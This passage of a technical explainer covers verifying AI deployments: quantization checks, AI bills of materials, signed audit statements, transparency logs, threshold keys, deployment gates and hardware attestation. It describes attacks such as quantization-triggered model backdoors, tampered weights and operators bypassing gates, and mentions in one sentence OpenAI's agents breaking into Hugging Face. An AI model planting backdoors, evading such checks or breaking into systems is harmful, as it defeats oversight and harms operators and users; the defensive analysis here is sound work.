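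Sharif, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, has the same problem. According to Liu and Tsai, the draft records digests of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program, along with an allowed error for each layer. A targeted edit could stay within that error.

Rebuilding only a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N groups of weights, checking k random groups catches the change with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million groups. If 100 of them are altered, a 95% chance of catching the change takes checking up to 810,000 groups, and that number grows as the attacker alters fewer groups.

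Full rebuilding doesn't detect an attack hidden in the original weights. Researchers have shown that someone can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally and turn malicious only after quantization. The quantization itself is done correctly, so every rebuild matches. Liu and Tsai say their method doesn't cover this attack. They ran the published attack code on a small model and didn't get it to work, which is weak evidence either way. Testing the quantized file itself is a more direct defence.

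Their results also cover only Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, one Granite model, and llama.cpp running on CPUs. They didn't test GPTQ or AWQ, two quantization methods that run on GPUs, where results may vary more. Harbour's vLLM server is more likely to use such a format than GGUF, so its auditor can't assume that one compiler setting would make the weights reproducible. Some engines also quantize the weights while loading them, which leaves no quantized file to sign. The auditor would then have to record the original weights, the engine image and the setting that turns on quantization.

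## What does an AI bill of materials add?

Harbour's release manifest identifies seventeen items by digest, but the gateway image's digest, 41c7e09a, doesn't show that the image contains LiteLLM. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is a machine-readable inventory that names the models, data and software in an AI system and usually gives their versions, licences and origins. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) compares it to an ingredient list.

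The component names in an AI-BOM are most useful after the audit has ended. A scanner that compares them with new security advisories can find a package like LiteLLM 1.82.7 as soon as someone reports it, even though the image's digest still matches. Similarly, if researchers find a backdoor in a widely used model, operators can search for services whose models are derived from it.

### How the two formats describe a model

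Most AI-BOMs use CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, or SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains. Both began as formats for the ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, including its machine-learning part. SPDX 3.0 added profiles, or sets of extra fields, for AI and datasets.

| What to record | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
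|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with a model card inside | An AI package |
| Parent model | An ancestor in the model's "pedigree" | A "descendant of" link to another AI package |
| Datasets | References from the model card to data components | Dataset packages, with a "trained on" link from the model |
| Software | Components such as libraries and containers | Software packages, with "depends on" links |
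| Settings | Named properties of the model, or configuration files as components | Hyperparameter fields, or files with a "configures" link |

The main difference is that CycloneDX nests much of this information inside the model's entry, while SPDX stores separate items and the links between them. SPDX also separates the licence the publisher declares from the one the BOM's author concludes is correct. The *AIGen* tool (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) enters "NoAssertion" when the licence is unclear, which avoids presenting a guess as fact.

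The short entry below, with invented names, covers part of Harbour's inference server. It follows the pattern in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*.

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    { "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "harbour-chat",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "d6e95c37…" } ],
      "pedigree": { "ancestors": [       // the parent model
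        { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "openbase-14b" } ] },
      "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
        "task": "text-generation",
        "datasets": [ { "ref": "support-chats" } ] } } },
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "support-chats",
      "name": "support-chats-2025" },
    { "type": "container", "name": "harbour/inference",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "8f12b4a0…" } ] },
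    { "type": "library", "name": "vllm", "version": "0.14.1" },
    { "type": "file", "name": "engine-settings",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "6c3e91d5…" } ] }
  ]
}
```

The entry is valid, but it lists the parent model and the dataset by name without digests, so a reader can't tell which copy of either the developer used. Harbour also has to publish the rule for computing d6e95c37, because hashing a single weight file gives a different value.

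CycloneDX also lists services, meaning outside APIs that the software calls. If Harbour replaced its input guard with a vendor's API, the BOM could record the API's address and the kind of data Harbour sends to it. Harbour couldn't record a digest of the vendor's model, because it wouldn't have the files.

### Where the entries come from

Many AI-BOMs only repeat what somebody has declared. OWASP's AIBOM Generator takes the name of a Hugging Face model, reads its model card and other repository data, and rearranges them in CycloneDX format. If the publisher named the wrong dataset, the BOM will name it too. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) calls model cards "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence". Inventories built from deployment files have a similar weakness. Part of AICR, NVIDIA's toolkit for GPU clusters, collects the names of container images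 from the files used to set up a cluster, and it can record a digest only where those files contain one (pkg.go.dev, *bom*, 2026).

An inventory derived from build records is harder to get wrong. Harbour's release workflow could list every package it had installed by the end of the build. That list would show a change like the unplanned FlashInfer upgrade in vLLM's tests, which a list copied from the Dockerfile would miss.

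AIBoMGen applies the same idea to training. The developer submits a dataset, a starting model and some parameters, and the platform trains the model in its own container. The platform then computes digests of the inputs and outputs, writes a CycloneDX BOM, and signs both the BOM and an in-toto record of the run. Developers can't run their own code during training, so they have no easy way to falsify the record. Writing the BOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231.

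Those were small jobs on a single consumer GPU, and hashing the training data of a large language model would take far longer. The platform is a proof of concept that handles only classification and regression in TensorFlow, so the developer of Harbour's model couldn't use it. The auditor would also have to trust whoever ran the platform. And if a developer submits a poisoned dataset in a valid format, the BOM will record it accurately without indicating that it is poisoned.

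A third kind of inventory comes from watching the service while it runs. Google released k8s-aibom, an open-source tool for this, on 13 July 2026. *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026) explains that the tool monitors a Kubernetes cluster and looks for known AI software in container images, environment variables and start-up commands. It writes a CycloneDX BOM and sorts its findings into three categories, which would work roughly as follows for Harbour.

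| Label | When the tool uses it | Possible case at Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The configuration names the item explicitly | The start-up command contains `--model harbour-chat` |
| Inferred | The tool recognises a known pattern | An image whose name begins with `vllm/` must contain vLLM |
| Unresolved | AI software is present, but the tool can't establish which model it uses | The output guard picks its model after it starts |

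An auditor can use the labels to decide what to check first. An unresolved guard needs direct inspection, and an inferred engine needs a check against the image's digest. The pattern in the second row wouldn't match Harbour's own image, harbour/inference, so the tool would have to recognise vLLM some other way.

A "declared" label shows only that somebody wrote a name in the configuration. If an engineer replaced the files behind harbour-chat with a smaller model and left the command unchanged, k8s-aibom would produce the same BOM. The tool runs without privileged access to the machines, so it can read the running service's configuration but can't inspect the weights in GPU memory.

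Comparing AI bills of materials (BOMs) from different days catches many careless changes. Identical cluster states produce byte-identical BOMs, so any difference between two files reflects a real change, such as a new engine image or a guard that has disappeared.

However, Messenger's claims about the records go too far. The announcement calls them "cryptographically immutable", but the tool stores each BOM in a Google Cloud bucket under a rule that rejects a second file with the same name. That rule is an access control and involves no cryptography. It stops a hijacked program from overwriting old records, but the operator owns the bucket, so a dishonest one may be able to delete them.

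### How complete and accurate generated AI-BOMs are

The largest measurement covers declared inventories. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores its own output from 0 to 100 by counting filled fields. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

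| Field | Share of AI-BOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version of the model | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |

The average overstates how informative these files are, because every file earned the full 20 points for required fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which the generator can fill in for any model. Nearly every file also had a description, but only 211 of those descriptions were more than placeholder text.

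In another respect, the score is too harsh on publishers. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 files. The generator probably doesn't extract those fields, since Hugging Face's standard model-card template has a section on uses and it is hard to believe that no publisher filled it in. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may affect the results. Publishers do affect other fields. Technical limitations were recorded for 49.04% of models with a cited paper and a named dataset, compared with 7.16% of models with neither.

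The study measured whether fields were filled in, but their contents can still be false. The fields it lists don't include a digest of the model's files, so a BOM could get a perfect score without one.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Pepe and colleagues ran a small test of their own tool, AIGen, which writes SPDX files, on eight open-source projects. AIGen copies structured data such as hyperparameters from the project's records and uses a small language model to write the descriptive fields. The team graded the 124 resulting fields themselves, rating 59% as perfect and 32% as good, meaning they had minor omissions. The copied fields scored highest. The language model sometimes invented information, and it did poorly at describing limitations, which were often missing from the project's files.

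Tools for ordinary software make mistakes too, and an AI-BOM relies on the same methods for its package list. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) tests the SBOMs that GitHub produces by working out a repository's dependencies with each programming language's own tools, then accepting a reported version only if it matches exactly. On Python projects, *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that gh-sbom, a tool for exporting SBOMs from GitHub, gave the right package version 66.6% of the time. Tools did poorly on licences and suppliers. An error of one version would be enough to hide LiteLLM 1.82.7 from a scanner.

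### Turning the list into evidence

Anyone with access can edit or replace an unsigned BOM. To make the BOM usable as evidence, Harbour places all of it in an in-toto statement as the predicate, identifies the release by its digest, and signs the envelope, as it does for provenance.

```
{
  "_type": "…/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [ { "name": "harbour-audited-1",
                 "digest": { "sha256": "7d20c4ee…" } } ],
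  "predicateType": "…/bom",        // a CycloneDX document
  "predicate": { "bomFormat": "CycloneDX", "components": [ … ] }
}
```

If Harbour attached the BOM to the digest of the inference image, 8f12b4a0, a verifier who checked that image would learn nothing reliable about the weights, which arrive separately. The digest of the release manifest, 7d20c4ee, covers both, so the verifier can compare the digests inside the BOM with the lines of the manifest. Any component with no matching line needs an explanation. *TAIBOM* (2025), which argues that existing AI-BOM standards offer too few guarantees of trust, extends this to a chain of signed statements that runs from the dataset through training to inference.

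Signing a BOM makes later changes to the text detectable and identifies who vouches for it. The signature would still be valid if AIGen's language model had invented one of the limitations listed. Signing also can't show that the list is complete. CycloneDX lets authors mark a list as complete, incomplete or unknown, but that mark is another claim by the same author. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) therefore limits what each piece of evidence may establish. Under its scheme, a BOM can support a claim about which parts exist, but a gate must reject it as proof that the assembled system meets a requirement.

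The signed BOM may also differ from what runs. An image can contain a library that vLLM doesn't import, and at start-up the engine can load an adapter that isn't in the signed BOM. Comparing the signed BOM with one from k8s-aibom would expose some of these differences, as long as they appear in the cluster's configuration.

### What governments ask for

Official interest in AI-BOMs has grown quickly, but no binding rule yet requires operators to tie an inventory to the digest of the release they run.

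In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that software bills of materials should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 group published a shared vision on 12 June 2025, according to *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. The detailed list of minimum elements followed on 12 May 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports.

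The G7 list comes close to what Harbour's auditor needs. It includes a digest of the model, a digest of each dataset, and the signature of the BOM's author. But the elements are not mandatory. The model digest may cover the weights or some "other model related artifacts", and a BOM author who doesn't have the file may enter "unknown". The list also has no digest for the system as a whole, so a BOM could contain every element and still not identify the system prompt or the guards' thresholds. The group warns that a BOM isn't sufficient without tools such as vulnerability scanners.

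A separate update, also guidance, covers bills of materials for all software. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the update replaces a 2021 US list and applies to AI software and online services. NCSC New Zealand's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026) announced it on 31 July.

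The EU's AI Act legally requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The documentation must cover software versions, training data and signed test reports, among other things, but the Act doesn't require a bill of materials or digests. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, after a delay that The National Law Review reported in July 2026. A chatbot that answers questions about parcels probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the G7 list could help companies meet some of the Act's duties.

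As adopted in 2024, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up a bill of materials in a common machine-readable format from 11 December 2027. The list need only cover top-level dependencies, so for Harbour's inference image it could include vLLM but omit the hundreds of packages beneath it. The Act's text does not require digests.

A stricter technical guideline from the German agency BSI, meant to prepare manufacturers for the Act, requires a digest for each deployable component. The digest ties a BOM entry to a file, but a manufacturer can comply without showing that any machine runs that file. Harbour's auditor would have to require the stronger link, a signed BOM bound to 7d20c4ee, in the audit contract.

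## Can an auditor's signature be made a condition of deployment?

A contract clause depends on Harbour to follow it and on someone else to notice if Harbour doesn't. An auditor can go further by signing the audited release and having a program block any release without that signature. How much this achieves depends mainly on what the auditor signs and who controls the program that checks the signature.

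### A statement with an expiry date

The auditor can use the same in-toto layers as Harbour's provenance. The subject is the digest of the release manifest, and the predicate holds the auditor's findings. The values below are invented.

```
{
  "_type": "…/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [ { "name": "harbour-audited-1",
                 "digest": { "sha256": "7d20c4ee…" } } ],
  "predicateType": "…/audit-statement/v1",
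  "predicate": {
    "scope": "parcel questions in English, on one GPU type",
    "tests": [ { "suite":  { "sha256": "b1f6…" },
                 "report": { "sha256": "90ce…" } } ],
    "result": "PASSED",
    "issued": "2026-10-01",
    "expires": "2026-12-30"
  }
}
```

The scope stops Harbour from presenting the result as evidence about answers in French. The digests of the tests and the report let the auditor keep both confidential and still let a regulator check that a copy handed over later matches the original. The files don't change after the expiry date, but by then people may have learned that one of the packages in them is malicious.

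No existing predicate has all these fields. SLSA's verification summary comes closest. It is designed to let a consumer rely on a verifier's decision without seeing the underlying records, which also lets a producer keep its build pipeline confidential. It has fields for the verifier, the policy and the result, and the verifier can add its own result labels. But the time of the check is optional, and there is no expiry field.

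Adding an expiry field wouldn't be safe, because SLSA requires consumers to ignore any field they don't recognise. A standard tool would skip the date and accept an expired audit. With a new predicate type, a tool that doesn't recognise the type finds no valid summary and rejects the release.

The test-result predicate from in-toto has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. It suits the testing part of an audit but has no field for an expiry date. The in-toto maintainers vet predicates for common uses and invite proposals for new ones, so an audit predicate could become a shared format.

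### SCITT

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), standardizes how to sign and log statements but leaves their contents open, so it could carry the auditor's statement in any format. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe its architecture in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*.

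The auditor signs a statement that names the issuer and the subject, then sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt offline. The service must also log its registration policies, so outsiders can see if somebody loosens them.

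Birkholz and colleagues say that transparency holds dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't prevent dishonesty. Different issuers may make conflicting statements about one release, and the verifier decides whom to believe. If Harbour's auditor finds a flaw in November, they should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. The October receipt remains valid, so a verifier that checks only that receipt will miss the correction.

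The architecture became a Proposed Standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, in late November the document on programming interfaces was with the RFC editor, and the IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December. The page also lists 39 related documents, many of them individual proposals for recording the actions of AI agents. One would tie the release of model weights to hardware evidence from the machine that loads them. Anyone can submit a draft, so a listing doesn't mean the IETF supports it.

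### Requiring several signers

If the auditor signs with a single key, anyone who steals it can approve any release. An audit firm can instead give keys to n people and accept a release only when k of them sign.

The Update Framework enforces a signing threshold with separate signatures. A file lists the accepted public keys and the threshold, and the verifier counts valid signatures from different keys. With a joint threshold signature, the group has one public key and each member holds a share of the private key. If the threshold is k, any k members can together produce a single signature that looks like an ordinary one.

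In a small 2-of-3 example, the shares come from the line 7 + 3x, using arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers start again from 0 after 10. The private key is the line's value at 0, which is 7, and the shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key. For example, doubling the first share and subtracting the second gives 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. A single share gives no information about the key, because a line through one point can have any value at 0. A rule that needs three signers uses a parabola instead of a line.

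Real schemes use numbers with about 77 digits, and the members never reassemble the key. Each member computes part of the signature from their own share. In the common schemes, the parts combine with the same weights as the shares, here 2 and −1.

A joint signature is convenient when the checking device can store only one key, but it doesn't show which members signed. Separate signatures are better for audit statements that may become evidence in a dispute, because they identify each signer.

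Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of five keys in a year, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker needs at least three:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%. The drawback is that too many signers may be ill or travelling when Harbour needs a release. The last column is based on an assumed 10% chance that each signer is unavailable on a given day.

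| Rule | Attacker gets enough keys in a year | Too few signers on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

These figures hold only if each key is compromised independently, and that independence is easy to lose. If three of the five signers keep their keys in one cloud account, and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into it, the 3-of-5 rule fails 5% of the time, the same as a single key. A 1% chance of an event that exposes all five keys, such as a malicious update to the signing program, raises the failure rate from 0.12% to about 1.1%. LiteLLM lost its publishing credentials through one compromised scanner because they were all in the same environment.

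Thresholds also don't help if all five signers rely on the same faulty test report. And if Harbour's own staff hold three of the five keys, Harbour can approve its releases alone. The rule should require signatures from both Harbour and the auditor, for example two from each.

### Who controls the gate

Sigstore's policy-controller, Kyverno (an open-source policy engine for Kubernetes) and Google's Binary Authorization are admission controllers that can block container images lacking an approved signature.

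An admission controller checks images, but the auditor signed the manifest. The auditor could add all five image digests as subjects of the statement. But while the statements for two releases are both valid, an engineer could deploy a mix of images from both, just as an attacker can mix model files that were signed one by one. To prevent this, the controller also needs a rule that compares the whole deployment with one manifest. The weights would need a separate check, because they usually arrive after the controller's check.

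Harbour's administrators can turn these gates off. By default, policy-controller checks only the parts of the cluster that an administrator has labelled. Kyverno can report violations without blocking them. Binary Authorization's "break-glass" option lets an engineer deploy a blocked image and logs the override. Operators need such options in an outage, and the gates still catch careless changes, but they don't stop an operator that wants to bypass them.

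A key service can be outside Harbour's control. It works with encrypted weights.

1. The weights' owner encrypts them and gives the decryption key to a service that the owner or the auditor runs.
2. Harbour's inference server starts in a confidential VM and asks for the key, sending a hardware report of the software it has loaded.
3. The key service compares the report's measurement with the value for the countersigned release and checks that the auditor's statement hasn't expired.
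4. If both checks pass, the service sends the key, encrypted so that only that VM can read it.

This gate works against Harbour as long as Harbour has never had an unencrypted copy of the weights. If Harbour fine-tuned the model on its own machines, it already has one and doesn't need the key. The gate only stops the protected weights from running in an unapproved stack, so Harbour could still serve its customers a different model.

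The customer's own program can catch that substitution by requesting and checking the hardware report and the auditor's statement before it sends a question. If either is missing or wrong, the program closes the connection.

| Gate | Who controls it | Does it stop a dishonest Harbour? |
|---|---|---|
| Admission controller | Harbour | No |
| Key service | The weights' owner or the auditor | Yes, for weights that Harbour has never held unencrypted |
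| Check in the customer's program | The customer, or whoever wrote the program | Yes, unless Harbour supplies the program |

The last row rules out a chat page on Harbour's website, because Harbour could remove the check from the page. With the key service, a machine that already has the key can keep running after the auditor withdraws approval, so the auditor could require the approved software to delete the weights when the statement expires. Harbour also can't start new replicas if the key service goes down.

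### The Code Transparency Service

In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues propose a design in which the customer's program makes the check. Delignat-Lavaud and Fournet also worked on the SCITT architecture. The paper argues that users can't review every version of a cloud service before it runs, because reviewers miss serious flaws for years and services are often updated weekly, sometimes with urgent security fixes. Its Code Transparency Service (CTS) therefore records every version first, so that auditors can examine any of them later.

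If Harbour used CTS, an update would work as follows.

1. Harbour reviews the new image and signs a claim that contains its digest.
2. CTS checks the claim against its registration policy, adds it to a public append-only ledger and returns a receipt.
3. Harbour sends the image, claim and receipt to its cloud provider, which starts the image in protected hardware.
4. The customer's program connects and checks that the digest in the hardware report matches the one in the claim, that Harbour signed the claim, and that the receipt is valid.

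The receipt contains the ledger's signed overall digest and the few intermediate digests needed to recompute it from one claim. With eight claims in the ledger, a receipt needs three intermediate digests, and with a million it needs about twenty. The customer's program can check the receipt without contacting CTS.

The design targets attacks on selected customers. Suppose a government forces Harbour to route one customer's questions to a version that secretly copies them. Harbour signs this version as a security update, the hardware reports it correctly, and the answers look normal. But the customer's program won't connect without a receipt, so the malicious version has to appear in the public ledger, where an auditor may find it and prove that Harbour signed it. The customer's data may already have been copied by then, so the design protects customers only by deterring such attacks, and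 only if somebody reads the ledger.

Requiring an auditor's signature before deployment would make auditing more than a deterrent. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues allow registration policies that check other parties' claims, so a policy could reject Harbour's claim until the auditor's claim is in the ledger. Customers would then have to wait for the auditor before getting security fixes, which is the delay the design tries to avoid.

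An old receipt can also help an attacker, because a cloud provider might deploy last year's vulnerable version with its genuine claim. The design lets claims expire, or lets CTS issue fresh receipts proving that no newer claim has replaced the one in use. If Harbour's provider fetched a fresh receipt every day, customers would be at most a day behind the latest claim.

CTS itself runs in protected hardware. An attacker who broke that hardware could make CTS register claims that violate its policy or show different ledgers to different people. Saved receipts would be evidence of either, so auditors should keep their own copies.

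### Running the audit inside protected hardware

All the gates so far rely on the auditor's word that the tests passed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that reduces this reliance by running the tests inside protected hardware, which signs a report of what ran.

1. The developer may load the model into an enclave, which compresses it and reports the digests of the original and the compressed copy.
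2. The developer loads the encrypted model into a fresh enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the tests, and the hardware signs a report that ties the model, program and questions to one overall result. The report goes into a transparency log.
3. To serve customers, an enclave fetches the report from the log and stops if the digest of the model it is given doesn't match. Each answer comes with a report that links the model, prompt, answer and audit result.

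The developer can't train the model on the questions because it never sees them, and the auditor never sees the weights. The third step is also a gate that Harbour couldn't disable without changing the enclave's measurement.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic chat. The comparison GPU ran the model at 16-bit precision.

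| | Enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction puts the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The second figure compares CPUs outside an enclave with the GPU, and by the paper's prices the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times on GPUs with protected memory, but they haven't built that version.

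Large models would need compression or other changes, because enclaves have little memory and the team reports no support for protected computing across several GPUs. Everyone must trust the hardware maker, here Amazon. Running the audit on several makers' hardware reduces that dependence but creates more places where the secret weights and questions could leak.

The first step has a more basic problem. The team says this step lets a developer deploy the full model while convincing others that an audit of the compressed copy is a valid approximation. But the hardware report proves only that the compressed copy came from the full model. In the team's tests, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the full-precision one on general knowledge, partly because the context sizes differed. Harbour's auditor should test the copy that customers will use.

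The prototype also tests only the model. Harbour's guards and system prompt affect the answers too, so the auditor would have to put them inside the protected machines and include them in the tests. The protocol works better for automatic tests that produce a score than for weeks of manual probing by experts, because hardware cannot certify the experts' judgment.

### Signing releases that change every day

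A full audit of Harbour takes weeks, but its engineers may edit the system prompt any day. If the auditor signs only fully tested releases, the gate will block almost every release, and the engineers will look for the override. Testing each release in full would also cost too much. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in API credits for one investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

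The auditor can sign different kinds of statements for different changes, each with its own predicate type so that a gate can distinguish them. The periods below are only examples.

| Change since the last full audit | What the auditor can sign | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| None | A full audit statement | Three months |
| New version of a library or the inference engine | A statement that named automatic tests passed, with a list of the changed manifest lines | Two weeks |
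| Urgent security fix | A statement that the auditor has seen the change but hasn't tested the release | Three days |
| New weights, system prompt or guard model | Nothing until the auditor has repeated the relevant tests | – |

The auditor should run the automatic tests on their own machines, since otherwise Harbour could change the tests or the results. The tests must compare answers as well as check that the service starts, because a new vLLM version can change a model's outputs without causing an error.

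The auditor also needs to compare each release with the last fully audited one. If the auditor compared it only with the previous day's release and tolerated a one-point fall in the rate of correct refusals, thirty releases could lower the rate by thirty points without failing a test.

The auditor can approve some settings in advance. Harbour's input guard blocks a question whose score passes the threshold, so a guard set at 0.4 blocks everything it would block at 0.6. If the auditor has tested 0.6 and found it safe enough, lower values are no less safe, though they may block more questions from genuine customers. The auditor can sign one manifest for each value Harbour may need. This reasoning doesn't apply to the system prompt, where a small edit can have unexpected effects.

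### What the new audit laws require

Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The law requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

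The audit covers a company's conduct. The law firm Akerman says its purpose is to determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes audit rules on access, reporting, retention and publication, none of which ties the result to the digest of a release. The bill also requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. That is closer to a condition of deployment, but the developer writes the report itself. Harbour isn't a frontier developer, so the Act probably wouldn't apply to it.

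California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026 according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI models and systems. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the organisations. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Neither summary mentions artifact digests. The registry could still help, because a deployment gate needs a list of accepted signers, and the state could publish each auditor's public key there.

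*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding third-party evaluators and that OpenAI had promised to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could record the digest of each release as it ships, which an annual auditor can't do. But their signature would become a condition of deployment only if the company also gave them a signing key and made its deployment gate require the signature.

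## How does a build record reach the machine that answers the request?

Provenance, model signatures and audit statements describe files, while a hardware report describes a running machine through a measurement that is only a long number. To connect them, somebody has to calculate from the build the number a machine will report if it starts exactly those files, and publish it where a customer's program can find it.

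### Attester, verifier and relying party

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published as RFC 9334, names the parties to such a check. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier evaluates that evidence under a policy and produces a result. The relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester. Two other roles supply what the verifier needs to know in advance.

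| Role | Who fills it for Harbour's inference server |
|---|---|
| Attester | The confidential VM that runs the server |
| Endorser, who vouches for the hardware | AMD or Intel, which certifies the processor's signing key |
| Reference value provider | Whoever computed the expected measurement |
| Verifier | A program on the customer's or auditor's computer, or a service that a chip maker runs |
| Relying party | The customer, or the key service that guards the weights |

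An auditor should care most about the reference value provider, since Harbour could announce a value that matches hostile software.

Opinions differ on who should be the verifier. According to a draft listed in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic for every relying party to examine evidence, and most can be expected to delegate the job. Tinfoil has its customers' software do the checking because it thinks a third-party verification service would only move the trust elsewhere.

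### From the build to the encrypted connection

Suppose Harbour packs its inference server into a machine image for a confidential VM. The chain then has six steps.

1. The release workflow builds the image and calculates the measurement that a processor would produce from it. On AMD processors, according to the hosting company Onidel, the inputs are the firmware, the kernel with its start-up options and early file system, the processor model, and the number of virtual processors. The same files therefore give different values on a 16-processor and a 32-processor machine, and Harbour needs a reference value for each size it uses. Say the value for its usual size begins e52a.
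2. The workflow puts e52a in a build attestation, signs it under its GitHub identity, and Sigstore logs it.
3. The confidential VM boots, and the processor measures the firmware and kernel. The kernel's start-up options contain the root digest of the system disk, so the measurement covers every file on that disk as well.
4. The machine creates a key pair in its protected memory and asks the processor for a report. The processor signs the measurement together with a digest of the public key.
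5. The customer's program checks the processor's signature against the chip maker's root certificate. It then finds the log entry, checks that the expected workflow signed it, and compares the two values.
6. The program opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server uses the public key from the report.

If the program skipped the last step, Harbour could copy a genuine report from an audited machine and answer from a different one. The step prevents this because the private key that belongs to the report never leaves the audited machine, so the other machine can't complete the connection.

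AMD's processors represent the start-up software with one value. Intel's equivalent, TDX, keeps a fixed value for the firmware and four registers that software can only add to. Each addition replaces a register's value with the SHA-384 digest of the old value and the new item. A toy version multiplies the old value by 10, adds the item and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the kernel is 4, the options 9 and a helper program 2, the register goes from 0 to 4, 49 and then 7. If someone changes the options to 8, it ends at 94. In the toy version, an attacker could add another item that brings the register back to 7, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-384.

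A register's final value doesn't show which items went into it, so the machine also supplies a log of them. Phala tells users to replay this log and check that it produces the value in the signed report. Without this check, the machine's operator could edit the log to list harmless programs.

Whoever starts a machine with an AMD processor can also supply the expected digest, and the processor stops the boot if it calculates a different one, as Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains. This protects Harbour from a host that swaps its image, but it doesn't protect customers from Harbour, which could supply a different digest.

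### Tinfoil's chain

Tinfoil publishes a detailed account of a working chain. Each release has a configuration file that specifies the container images, the version of the machine image, a digest for the weights and the machine's resources. The company keeps this file in a public GitHub repository. When an engineer tags a release, a GitHub workflow calculates the expected measurements and publishes them in Sigstore's log. The kernel's start-up options include the configuration file's digest, so changing one line of the file changes the measurement. With invented values, Harbour's version would look like this:

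```
weights volume     root digest 5be7…  ─┐
inference/image    8f12b4a0           ─┼─>  configuration file  90d4…
engine settings    6c3e91d5           ─┘

firmware
kernel                                ─┐
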